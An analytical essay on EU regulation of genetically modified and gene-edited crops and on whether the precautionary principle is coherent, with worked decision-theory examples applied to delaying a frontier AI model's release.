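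A 2015 EU directive let each government forbid the cultivation of an approved GM crop without disputing EFSA's risk assessment, as a European Parliament summary explains. By that October, 17 countries had opted out for their whole territory and two others for some of their regions. The Commission proposed a similar right to ban GM food and feed, but the Parliament rejected it. Members had objected that it could endanger livestock farming, according to the legislative tracker Parltrack. Europe thus remained a major buyer of GM crops even though it was one of the strictest places in the world to grow them.

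### Evidence of harm

The most thorough review of the evidence is a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its committee found little evidence connecting GM crops with agronomic or environmental problems, according to *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate*, an article on African regulation. The committee also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Western Europe, where they mostly had not, and found no difference it could attribute to GM food. A comparison of whole populations would miss a small effect, but the result is evidence against a large one.

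The evidence on wildlife and weeds is more mixed. In British government trials that reported in 2003, fields of herbicide-tolerant beet and rapeseed had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects than conventional fields, while herbicide-tolerant maize fields had more. Weeds can also become resistant if farmers spray the same herbicide year after year, and farmers may then need to spray more. EU lawmakers accept that any herbicide-tolerant crop carries this risk, however it was bred, but only GM varieties need the special approval.

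Most of this evidence did not exist in 1999, so it can't show that caution was unreasonable then. It does weaken the case for keeping the same rules decades later. Some critics still fear a rare, irreversible disaster, which a good record cannot rule out.

### Yields on farms and in whole countries

European caution also meant forgoing the benefits of crops that farmers did not grow. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies that compared GM and conventional soya, maize or cotton on farms or test plots. On average the GM crops yielded 22 per cent more, needed 37 per cent less pesticide and earned farmers 68 per cent more profit, even though the seed was more expensive. Their potential yield is no higher, but they lose less of it to insects and weeds.

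The results behind these averages differ widely by type of crop. Insect-resistant crops yielded 25 per cent more and needed 42 per cent less pesticide. Herbicide-tolerant crops yielded 9 per cent more, but the quantity of pesticide rose by an estimated 2 per cent. That estimate comes from only seven datasets, and its margin of error runs from a 20 per cent fall to a 25 per cent rise. Farmers growing these crops still spent a quarter less on pesticide, because glyphosate is cheap. *Genetically modified organisms*, a 2022 review of regulation, estimates that GM traits cut pesticide use worldwide by 8.3 per cent, much less than the 37 per cent in the farm studies.

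Several of the 147 studies did not report sample sizes or measures of variance, so Klümper and Qaim could not give more weight to the more precise ones. Reported yield gains were 12 percentage points higher in peer-reviewed journals than elsewhere. They attribute this partly to weak reports by campaign groups, but journals may also prefer large effects. Industry funding made no measurable difference. A bigger problem is that farmers choose their own seed, so if more skilled farmers switched to modified seed first, part of the yield gain reflects their skill.

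*National and global impacts of genetically modified crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2022) uses national yields of 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. It compares crops that have GM varieties with crops that don't, such as wheat and rice; countries that allow planting with countries that ban it; and the years before approval with the years after. Combining these comparisons removes the effects of a drought that hits every crop in a country, or of a worldwide improvement in maize seed. Yields of crops with GM varieties moved in step with those elsewhere before approval, but ten years after it they were about 40 per cent higher than expected from the comparisons.

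The gains came mainly in warm, poor countries, where pests do more damage and farmers can afford less protection. GM maize would raise yields by an estimated 64 per cent in a country like India. In a country with the income and climate of the United States, the two economists found an effect only for cotton. Critics of GM crops cite results like this to argue that Europe gave up very little.

The finding for rich countries is imprecise, however. The estimated gain for maize in a country like the United States is 0.7 per cent a year, or about 8 per cent after 11 years, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 9 per cent to a gain of 28 per cent, so a modest gain is still possible. American farmers also plant GM maize, soya and rapeseed because these crops make weeds and insects cheaper to control. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026), a consultant's estimate, attributes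 32 per cent of farmers' income gains from GM crops to lower costs.

### A third of the potential gain

Hansen and Wingender also estimated what the bans cost worldwide. They applied their yield effects to each country's 2019 harvest and found that GM crops had added $39 billion to the value of global farm output. They calculated that output would have been a further $69 billion higher if every country with a ban had lifted it ten years earlier. The world had therefore gained 36 per cent of a possible $108 billion.

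The $69 billion estimate assumes that farmers in the countries with bans would have adopted the seeds as quickly and successfully as farmers elsewhere. It also values the extra harvest at existing prices, although 28 per cent more maize would surely have made maize cheaper. Both assumptions probably inflate the figure, while leaving out savings on weed and pest control lowers it. The largest estimated losses are in sub-Saharan Africa, where few countries have grown GM crops, so the economists had to extrapolate from other regions.

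Europe is responsible for only part of this loss. Hansen and Wingender cite research that many African governments banned GM crops with their exports to Europe in mind. Mexico legalised GM soya in 2012 but withdrew permission almost at once, after honey producers feared losing sales in Europe. Nobody has estimated how many of the bans would have disappeared if Europe had allowed cultivation.

### 33 million tonnes a year

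Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim, a co-author of the 2014 meta-analysis, estimated how much Europe's policy harms the climate. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, summarises their work in *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops*. The three researchers assumed that the EU grew GM maize, soya, cotton, rapeseed and sugar beet in the same proportions as the United States did in 2017. Based on earlier studies of industrialised countries, they put the yield gain at 9.7 per cent for insect resistance and 6.5 per cent for herbicide tolerance.

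Higher yields in Europe would reduce the land farmers elsewhere need, so forests and grassland would keep their carbon. The three researchers estimate the saving at 33 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, including 21 million from maize and 9 million from rapeseed. The total equals 7.5 per cent of the EU's agricultural emissions in 2017, though much of the saving would come from land outside Europe.

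The calculation assumes that every extra tonne grown in Europe means one tonne less grown elsewhere. The researchers concede that this probably overstates the benefit, because a larger harvest lowers prices and people then buy more. They think that leaving out the countries that would have followed Europe's example more than offsets this, but they give no figure. The result also depends on yield gains in rich countries, which Hansen and Wingender could neither confirm nor rule out. If GM maize and rapeseed yielded no more in Europe than ordinary varieties, most of the 33-million-tonne benefit would disappear.

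Estimates of how much cropland GM crops save vary widely. Hansen and Wingender calculate that without GM crops the world would have needed 48 million more hectares of cropland, an area the size of Spain. Purdue University's *Model predicts elimination of GMO crops would cause hike in greenhouse gas* (2016) reports that economists there used a model of the world economy to simulate a ban on GM maize, soya and cotton and got 3.1 million hectares, about a fifteenth as much. Part of the gap arises because Hansen and Wingender keep each country's output fixed, whereas in Purdue's model food prices rise, people buy less, and farmers get more from the land they have. The Purdue team still found that the ban would release 0.92 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in total, not per year.

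The three figures most often cited in favour of GM crops all match studies that Qaim co-wrote, so they are not independent of one another. *The global scientific consensus on genetically modified crop risk assessments*, a 2026 review, cites all three: a 22 per cent yield gain, up to 37 per cent less pesticide and 33 million tonnes of avoided emissions.

### What consumers wanted

None of these estimates assigns a value to consumers' wish to avoid GM food. In a 2010 EU survey, Europeans saw no benefit in such food and thought it was probably unsafe. If people would pay to avoid it, growing it makes them worse off even if their fear is mistaken. Organic farmers also worry that pollen from a neighbour's GM field will contaminate their crop.

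This objection supports labels and minimum distances between fields better than it supports a ban, since shoppers who dislike GM food can refuse it if they can recognise it. European labelling kept most GM food off the shelves but left shoppers without information about animal feed, the main use of GM crops in Europe.

### Gene-edited plants, from 2018 to 2028

Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often by deleting or replacing a few letters, without adding genes from another species. Breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the EU's 2001 directive on GM organisms exempts plants made this way. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups argued in court that newer techniques should not be exempt.

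On 25 July 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that plants produced by any form of mutagenesis, the deliberate creation of mutations, count as GM organisms (*Judgment in Case C-528/16 Confédération paysanne and Others v Premier ministre*, 2018). Only techniques with a long safety record are exempt from GM rules. The Court reasoned that newer techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that exempting them would go against the precautionary principle. A plant with one deliberate mutation therefore needed GM approval, even though a plant with thousands of random mutations did not. Four months earlier, the US Department of Agriculture had announced that it would not regulate gene-edited plants that conventional breeding could have produced.

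The European rule was also hard to enforce. Laboratories cannot tell a gene-edited plant from a conventional one if both have the same DNA sequence, so inspectors could not reliably find such plants in imports.

Changing the law took ten years, to within eight days. Most of the dates come from the European Commission, which first proposed the change, and the date of the political deal comes from Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*.

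| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice judgment | 25 July 2018 | |
| Member states ask the Commission for a study | 8 November 2019 | 15 |
| Commission publishes the study | 29 April 2021 | 18 |
| Commission proposes a new law | 5 July 2023 | 26 |
| Parliament and member states reach a deal | 4 December 2025 | 29 |
| Final adoption | 17 June 2026 | 6 |
| New rules apply | 17 July 2028 | 25 |

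The result is Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant obtained by targeted mutation may have any number of DNA letters deleted at a given place, but no more than 20 inserted or replaced. Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain at most three such changes. Breeders may also insert DNA from plants they could have crossed with the crop, under separate conditions. In total, a plant may have at most 20 changes per set of chromosomes, so 40 in maize, which has two sets, and 120 in bread wheat, which has six.

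Category 1 plants need no GM risk assessment, but the company must show that its plant meets the criteria. If it applies before selling the product, EFSA has 30 working days to check the plant against them, and the Commission has another 30 to decide. Seed bags must carry the label "NGT-1", but food needs no GM label, and organic farmers may not use the plants. According to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, all other gene-edited plants fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, approval and a GM label. Governments can still forbid their cultivation.

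The size and number of genetic changes predict risk imperfectly, because a single deletion can alter how much of a natural toxin a plant makes. Supporters can answer that conventional breeding may produce the same deletion without any check. Category 1 plants also remain subject to ordinary food law, and a food whose composition changes significantly needs a separate safety assessment.

Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. Older GM crops with foreign genes also stay under the old law. The new regulation will therefore recover almost none of the forgone benefits in the studies above, which all concern herbicide-tolerant and insect-resistant crops. It opens the way for other traits, such as resistance to drought or plant disease.

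### The principle or the voting system?

The precautionary principle caused some of the delay. EU lawmakers required approval for every product because they wanted to act before anyone had proved harm, and the Court relied on the principle when it extended the requirement to gene editing. But the principle does not explain why products remained blocked after EFSA had assessed them. According to the European Commission, most objections from governments that voted no were not scientific.

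The voting system can't be the whole explanation either. The committees deadlocked over feed as regularly as over cultivation, yet the Commission approved feed. In 1998 a committee of member states had approved a GM maize by ten votes to one, but public opinion then changed. The harm from refusal was also unequal, because refusing feed would have hurt Europe's livestock farmers, whereas refusing seeds denied growers a benefit they had never had.

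The timing of the steps probably mattered too. Hansen and Wingender cite research on South America, where Bolivia and Colombia let companies carry out risk assessments and field trials at the same time and approved GM crops before opposition had spread from Europe. Peru required companies to do one after the other, and by the time they had finished, opponents were strong enough to stop them. Europe's slow procedure also gave opponents there time to organize.

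The effect of deadlock depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under REACH, the authorities had to prove that DEHP in imported goods was dangerous, so those goods stayed on sale through nearly 12 years of argument. A similar delay kept GM crops out of the fields. Environmental groups wanted a stricter rule requiring a qualified majority for any approval, according to Greenpeace's *Commission revises EU decision making rules in move to avoid blame*. Member states never reached such a majority between 2003 and 2015, so under that rule the EU would have approved no GM products in those years, including the feed its livestock depended on.

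A new law also needs a qualified majority of member states, and without one the old law stays in force. That helps explain why the rules on gene editing took so long to change after the Commission's own study found them unsuitable in 2021. Part of the dispute was about seed patents, not safety. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) also records objections from the parliaments of Cyprus and Hungary that the EU was overstepping its powers.

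The final text kept the precautionary principle in its first article, but for category 1 plants the Commission will decide under an advisory procedure, in which member states give an opinion but cannot block the decision.

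## Is the precautionary principle coherent?

Some critics argue that nobody could follow the precautionary principle consistently. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, holds that its strong form forbids every option, including the precautions themselves. Martin Peterson, a philosopher of risk, argues that the principle clashes with other conditions that any rational decision-maker should accept. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, points out that such a clash is not a contradiction within the principle itself. Its defenders can therefore keep it by giving up one of the other conditions.

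### The charge of paralysis

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), Sunstein argues that the strong form of the principle rules out every step open to a regulator. It forbids any step that creates a risk of harm until someone has shown that the step is safe, and every step creates some risk, whether it is approving a product, banning it or doing nothing. In a later essay, *Precautions & nature*, he calls this the real problem with the strongest versions of the principle.

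Golden rice, which scientists engineered to contain a precursor of vitamin A, illustrates the difficulty. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Approving the rice could have unknown effects on health or wild plants, and refusing it could let some children go blind who would otherwise have eaten it, so a government can't rule out harm either way. Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the principle only because they notice some of these risks and overlook others. They fear new and man-made dangers more than familiar ones, and a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, so refusing the rice looks cautious to them.

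A defender can answer that the Wingspread statement covers activities, and that refusing a product is not an activity. On this reading, a regulator can refuse the rice and follow the strong form without contradiction. But the regulator then ignores every harm that a refusal causes, which reflects a preference for the status quo more than caution.

A better answer is to set a minimum standard of evidence. Every option carries some risk, but the risks differ greatly in size and in how well scientists have established them. If only harms with a plausible mechanism and a non-negligible likelihood count, the strong form no longer forbids everything. It may even favour golden rice, since doctors have documented the harm from vitamin A deficiency and nobody has documented harm from the rice. Ahteensuu (2007) reviews the usual objections and concludes that the burden of proof still seems to lie with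 those who reject the principle.

Sunstein does not object to the weak form, but others find it too obvious to matter. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, calls it a truism in theory, because no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before a cost-effective measure. But in practice some laws, such as the American chemicals law of 1976, have come close to demanding such certainty, and the weak form is a real objection to them.

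### Peterson's theorem

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Peterson looked for a consequence of the principle so modest that every supporter would have to accept it, without trying to define the principle itself. He then showed that this consequence can't be combined with three other conditions. He proved two such theorems, and the stronger one is below.

In the table, X, Y and Z are acts, such as using a pesticide or not using it. The outcomes a, b and c are ordinary, listed from best to worst, and p is a catastrophe, which Peterson calls a "fatal" outcome. X ≺ Y means that Y is preferred to X, X ≾ Y that Y is at least as good, and X ~ Y that they are equally good. A subscript l compares likelihood, so a ≺ₗ b means that b is more likely than a. The notation is slightly simplified from Stefánsson's restatement of the theorem.

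| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution, or PP(δ) | If X and Y could lead to equally bad catastrophes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and Y is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer X | Let x and y be the catastrophes under X and Y. If x* ≾ₗ x and (x*; y*) ≾ₗ (x; y), then Y ≺ X |
| Archimedes | Some non-negligible rise in the likelihood of catastrophe can be offset exactly by making a better ordinary outcome more likely relative to a worse one | For X = [a, b, …, c, p] there is an X′ = [aʲ, bᵏ, …, cˡ, pᵐ] with a ≺ₗ aʲ, p ≺ₗ pᵐ and X ~ X′ |
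| Dominance | If X turns out at least as well as Y in every possible state of the world, Y is not preferred to X | If Y(s) ≾ X(s) for every state s, then not X ≺ Y |
| Total order | Preferences cover every pair of acts, never run both ways, and are transitive | If X ≺ Y, then not Y ≺ X. If X ≾ Y and Y ≾ Z, then X ≾ Z |

In the first row, x* is an outcome just likely enough to count, and (x*; y*) is the smallest gap in likelihood that counts as "sufficiently more likely". Peterson left both thresholds vague on purpose. In the second row, pᵐ means the act can lead to the catastrophe in m different ways, which makes the catastrophe more likely but no worse.

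Stefánsson later proved the contradiction from weaker assumptions. He dropped Dominance, required only transitivity rather than a total order, and replaced "offset exactly" with "at least offset". The theorem needs only rankings of likelihood, but percentages make the small steps of the proof easier to follow. Suppose a gap of one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe is enough for PP(δ) to apply, and act A carries a 1 per cent chance. By the trade-off condition, some act B with a 1.4 per cent chance brings enough ordinary benefit to be at least as good as A. In the same way, some act C with a 1.8 per cent chance is at least as good as B, and some act D with a 2.2 per cent chance is at least as good as C. By transitivity, D is at least as good as A. But D's chance of catastrophe is 1.2 points higher than A's, so under PP(δ) A must be better than D.

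### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem accepts the theorem's logic but disputes its premises. He objects that Peterson assumes a decision-maker who can list all the possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when nobody can. The people who approved CFCs, for example, did not foresee damage to the ozone layer. Stefánsson concedes that the theorem doesn't cover such cases, but adds that no one has yet formulated a precise rule for them, precautionary or otherwise. Even if Boyer-Kassem is right, the theorem still applies to the many decisions in which regulators know the possible harms.

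Boyer-Kassem also rejects the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this theorem. Peterson describes the idea behind precaution as the view that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. Anyone who holds that view will deny that ordinary benefits can offset a higher chance of catastrophe. So Boyer-Kassem thinks the theorem merely shows that two opposite opinions conflict.

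Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, unintentionally strengthens this point. He shows that the conflict remains even if some outcomes can't be compared in value and some likelihoods can't be ranked. Besides precaution, he assumes only that in at least one pair of acts, the one sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. That assumption is an exception to PP(δ), which allows none, so the conflict is unsurprising.

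The dispute therefore depends on whether such exceptions exist. Stefánsson thinks they plainly do, and gives AI as an example. Many people accept AI research, even though they believe it makes a catastrophe more likely, because they expect safer roads and better medical diagnoses. A strict defender of precaution can reply that these people are making a mistake. But the strict view implies that no benefit, however large, could justify a significant rise in the risk of catastrophe, and most defenders of the principle don't want to accept that.

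Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that PP(δ) misrepresents precaution because it compares only the most likely catastrophe under each act. He imagines two ways of repairing a leaking nuclear power plant. With invented probabilities, suppose that repair Y kills the team in one situation, which has a 10 per cent chance, and repair X kills them in six other situations, each with a chance of about 5 per cent. Any cautious person would choose Y, because its total risk of death is 10 per cent and X's is about 30 per cent. PP(δ) favours X because it compares 10 per cent with 5.

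Stefánsson answers that decision theorists would merge the six situations into one, since they end in the same way, and that PP(δ) then favours Y. Boyer-Kassem had anticipated this reply, arguing that the six situations may really be different, such as explosions of six different devices, and that a good rule shouldn't depend on how someone describes the case. Stefánsson grants that PP(δ) is safe to use only where each act threatens a single catastrophe. That is enough for his purpose, because if precaution gives unacceptable results in the simplest cases, so will a more general version that includes them.

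According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson proposes keeping precaution as a guide to what officials should believe, but not to what they should do. When judging evidence, officials would prefer a false alarm to a missed harm and would consider the views of all experts. The European Commission's advice to take credible minority opinions seriously is a rule of this kind.

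### Small risks that add up

A regulator could ignore any catastrophic risk below a fixed level, instead of ignoring small differences between risks. Stefánsson shows that this version avoids the chain of small steps but still fails, because it can require the regulator to approve each of several products and then reject them as a group. Suppose the limit is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each of four chemicals carries a 0.3 per cent chance. Each is below the limit, but together they carry a chance of about 1.2 per cent, even if they don't interact.

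To avoid this, Stefánsson argues, the regulator would have to assess at once every chemical that anyone might ever submit, which is impossible. A running total would be more practical, but then the order of applications would matter, and a harmful old product could use up the allowance that a useful new one needs. This is a weakness of laws that assess one product at a time, as REACH mostly does and as a law on individual AI models would. Any fixed limit on individual risks has the same flaw, so the problem isn't specific to precaution.

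### Repairs by Gardiner and Steel

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, proposed in 2006 to restrict the principle to cases where a very cautious rule makes sense. The rule is maximin, under which one compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, it would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road. Gardiner took over three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

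- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can't accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, not merely imaginable.

Gardiner's conditions answer the objection that precaution leads to paralysis, because they exclude most everyday choices and most far-fetched fears. They also show where people disagree about frontier models. Few would claim to have reliable probabilities of an AI catastrophe. But a cancer patient who hopes for new medicines does care about the gains, and sceptics doubt that the catastrophe is realistic. The conditions don't settle how much the gains should count or whether the catastrophe is realistic.

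It is also not obvious that maximin is the right rule for cautious people. *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?* notes that others prefer minimax regret, which minimises the largest regret one might feel afterwards, and that the two rules can conflict. Suppose one option yields 0 units with bad luck and 100 with good luck, while another yields 1 and 2 respectively. Maximin favours the second option, because its worst result is 1 rather than 0. Minimax regret favours the first, because someone who chose it would miss out on at most 1 unit, whereas someone who chose the second could miss out on 98.

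In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel gives the principle a wider scope and adds a consistency test, under which the standard of evidence that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it. For example, governments replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. If a regulator bans CFCs because any plausible route to serious environmental harm is enough, the same standard rules out hydrofluorocarbons. The regulator must then demand stronger evidence, count only graver harms, or find another remedy. Among the measures that pass the test, Steel favours the less costly.

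This test is the most direct answer to Sunstein, since it turns his objection into a requirement on every proposed precaution. It also applies to people who ask for a pause in AI development. If they rely on the mere possibility of catastrophe, they must accept that a pause could also cause one, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. They need a standard that the risk from continued development meets and the risk from a pause doesn't. The test leaves a good deal open, because several standards can pass it in the same case.

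### Risks of total ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, want to reserve the strong form of the principle for harms that can spread through a whole system and end it permanently, such as human extinction. They borrow the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance, where it means a loss from which the player can't recover. A car accident doesn't qualify because one person's death doesn't make others more likely to die. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for all other risks.

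They give two reasons for treating ruin separately. One is that small risks accumulate when people take them repeatedly. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance is about 10 per cent after 1,000 exposures, 63 per cent after 10,000 and over 99 per cent after 50,000. Likewise, 100 AI model releases, each with an independent 0.1 per cent risk of ruin, would carry a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent. But ruin is certain in the long run only if the risk per exposure does not fall too quickly. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with every exposure, the total never exceeds 1 in 5,000.

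The other reason is that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But if two options both carry some chance of ruin, both have infinite expected harm, even if the chance is one in a billion for one and one in two for the other. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem for natural events by treating their risk as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of them. That is sensible, but it means that they too ignore risks below some level, which is inconsistent with treating the harm as infinite.

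### GM crops as a test

Taleb and colleagues' theory leaves small amounts of nuclear energy to cost-benefit analysis, because a reactor accident stays regional, but treats GM crops as a risk of ruin. The plants can crossbreed with wild relatives, after which nobody can remove the new genes. By 2014 almost 90 per cent of maize and 94 per cent of soya grown in America were genetically modified, so a hidden flaw would affect nearly everyone. Engineers also insert genes directly into crops, whereas ordinary breeding is slow enough for nature and farmers to weed out mistakes.

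Critics dispute that GM crops belong in the class of ruinous risks, and they have the better case. An irreversible change need not be ruinous. A gene for herbicide tolerance that escapes into a weed helps the weed only where farmers spray that herbicide. That would be a nuisance to farmers, but it is hard to see how it could end agriculture, let alone life on Earth. A change can spread everywhere and do little damage, which weakens Taleb and colleagues' argument that one can judge whether harm could spread without knowing what the harm would be.

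Their own example also points to a different cause. They illustrate the danger of planting a single crop everywhere with the nineteenth-century potato famine, in which ordinary potatoes failed. If uniformity is the danger, the remedy is to plant more varieties, regardless of how they were bred.

Taleb and colleagues make a stronger case when they dismiss the good safety record of GM crops, which they compare to surviving a round of Russian roulette. Even if the crops carried a 1 per cent risk of disaster every year, there would be about a 74 per cent chance of thirty harvests without one. But a short record proves just as little about every other new technology, so the lack of a long record can't put GM crops in the class without some plausible way for them to cause ruin.

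They also call the argument that GM crops could prevent famine deceitful, because they think hunger results mainly from bad policy. Even if it does, countries that ban the crops still give up the other benefits.

Frontier models fit the definition better, since human extinction would clearly count as ruin and researchers have described ways AI could cause it. Whether any of these is realistic is still disputed.

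### Counting the costs of both errors

The weak form needs a way to weigh the two errors of regulation, false alarms and missed harms, but it doesn't need a separate class of risks. Engineers developed signal detection theory to solve the same problem with radar, where they had to decide whether a mark on the screen was an aircraft.

Suppose a regulator tests a product. The result has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that result would be if the product were dangerous than if it were safe. The regulator keeps expected costs lowest by restricting the product whenever the ratio exceeds this threshold:

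threshold = (probability of safe ÷ probability of dangerous) × (extra cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a missed harm)

"Extra" means compared with the right decision. In the invented cases below, there is a 1 per cent chance before the test that the product is dangerous, and a false alarm costs 100 units.

| Extra cost of a missed harm | Threshold | When to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | Only if the evidence favours danger by more than 99 to 1 |
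| 9,900 | 1 | If the evidence favours danger at all |
| 100,000 | 0.099 | Unless the evidence favours safety by about 10 to 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00099 | Unless the evidence favours safety by about 1,000 to 1 |

In the last row the regulator restricts the product almost whatever the test shows, which is what supporters of the weak form mean by not waiting for certainty. In the first row it permits the product almost whatever the test shows, which corresponds to the innovation principle that large European companies have promoted since 2013. The modest version of that principle requires EU lawmakers to assess how every proposal would affect innovation, so they have to count forgone benefits. This version is compatible with the weak precautionary principle, because each describes one end of the same scale. In the rows between, the sensible course is to keep testing.

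The costs also determine who bears the burden of proof. A regulator in the situation described in the third row in effect asks the producer for evidence of safety, even without a general rule that producers must always supply it.

The strong versions can't be reconciled this way, and more research won't bring their supporters any closer. If someone treats a missed harm as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero and no evidence could justify approval. If they instead hold that speculative dangers must never hold back an innovation, the threshold becomes infinite and a restriction could never be justified, whatever the evidence.

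Better tests, however, help everyone who accepts finite costs. For the third row, suppose that test scores follow a bell curve. If dangerous products score on average only one standard deviation above safe ones, the best policy restricts about 97 per cent of safe products to catch nearly all dangerous ones. If the gap is four standard deviations, it restricts only about 8 per cent of safe products and still catches more than 99 per cent of dangerous ones. If people don't trust the tests at all, only their beliefs about costs and probabilities matter, and those who disagree about these will demand opposite policies.

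The method's weakness is that it relies on estimates of the cost of each error, which companies and campaigners will dispute, as they did over REACH.

### Regulatory sandboxes and general-purpose models

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try out a new product under supervision, usually for about six months and with a limited number of customers. The idea spread from financial regulation, and the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one for AI. A sandbox helps with both errors because its small scale limits the damage from a missed harm, which makes it safer for the regulator to wait, and because supervision produces better evidence.

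General-purpose models fit the scheme badly, because a regulator can't weigh the errors without knowing what people will do with the product. Software that assesses loan applications has one use, and a regulator can list the ways it might go wrong. A frontier model has an open-ended range of uses, some of them criminal, and people can combine it with other tools, so a regulator can't list every possible error or weigh the ones it has missed. It's also hard to confine a model to one country if people elsewhere can download a copy.

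This objection applies beyond sandboxes. If nobody can list the possible harms of a small trial, nobody can list those of a general release either, so the two-error method justifies neither release nor a ban. Regulators can still apply it to one hazard at a time. For example, they could ask whether a model gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon, and weigh the two errors for that question. Passing one such test wouldn't show that the model is safe overall.

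### A six-month delay

Suppose regulators are considering whether to hold back a new frontier model for six months while experts test it. With invented numbers, the delay forgoes 100 units of benefit and cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of L units, the delay prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × L. The delay is worthwhile only if this is more than 100, so L must exceed 100,000.

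If the model brings 100 units of benefit in six months, 100,000 units equal 500 years of its benefits. A serious accident whose harm equaled a few years of benefits would not justify the delay. Human extinction probably would, at least for those who count the people who would have lived in later centuries.

The answer depends heavily on how much the delay reduces the risk.

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Loss at which the delay breaks even |
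|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10,000 |
| 0.1 points | 100,000 |
| 0.01 points | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 points | 10,000,000 |

Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Two people who agree on the benefits and the potential loss can therefore reach opposite conclusions because their guesses at that probability differ by a factor of ten.

In the example, the reduction in risk could arise because the model has a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous and the testers would detect the danger in half of such cases. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this value of waiting in 1974 for the development of wilderness. A government that preserves a valley can still build there later, but it can't restore the valley after building. If it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it has a reason to wait, even when building looks slightly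 better today.

The argument for waiting depends on learning something during the delay. If testers would find nothing in six months, or if developers can discover a model's dangers only by watching people use it, the delay adds no safety and loses 100 units. The argument also depends on which choice is irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that others have downloaded, so waiting is worth more before releasing a downloadable model. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, since a medicine that arrives six months late can't help people who died in the meantime.

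### When experts disagree about the probability

Maximin surprisingly favours immediate release in this example. The worst outcome is a catastrophe with or without the delay, but immediate release brings 100 units first. Gardiner's conditions exclude the case, because neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum.

Stewart describes a rule that does better when experts offer a range of probabilities. It keeps only the options that are best under at least one estimate, then picks the one whose lowest expected value across the estimates is highest.

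| Estimate | Risk if released now | Risk after delay | Expected value of release | Expected value of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.05% | 0.04% | 100 − 100 = 0 | −80 |
| Pessimistic | 1.5% | 0.5% | 100 − 3,000 = −2,900 | −1,000 |

Release is better under the optimistic estimate and delay is better under the pessimistic one, so both options remain. The lowest value is −2,900 for release and −1,000 for delay, so the rule leads to delay. If the loss were only 5,000 units, release would be better under both estimates and the rule would lead to release.

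Stewart contrasts this with a proposal by Paul Bartha and his co-authors, including Steel, who reverse the order by avoiding catastrophe first and comparing expected values only afterwards. Their order would favour delay even with the smaller loss, as long as that loss still counted as a catastrophe, because delay lowers the risk under both estimates. Stewart's order suits people who think precaution should settle doubtful cases, while the reverse suits those who think it should come before everything else.

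### When the delay creates a risk of its own

In the example so far, the delay only reduces the risk. But a less careful competitor might use the six months to get ahead, or the delayed model might have helped defend against someone else's attack. Suppose that testing during the delay still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but the delay also adds a new chance of an equally bad catastrophe.

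| Risk added by the delay | Net cut in risk | Loss at which the delay breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 points | 100,000 |
| 0.04 points | 0.06 points | About 167,000 |
| 0.09 points | 0.01 points | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 points or more | None | The delay never pays |

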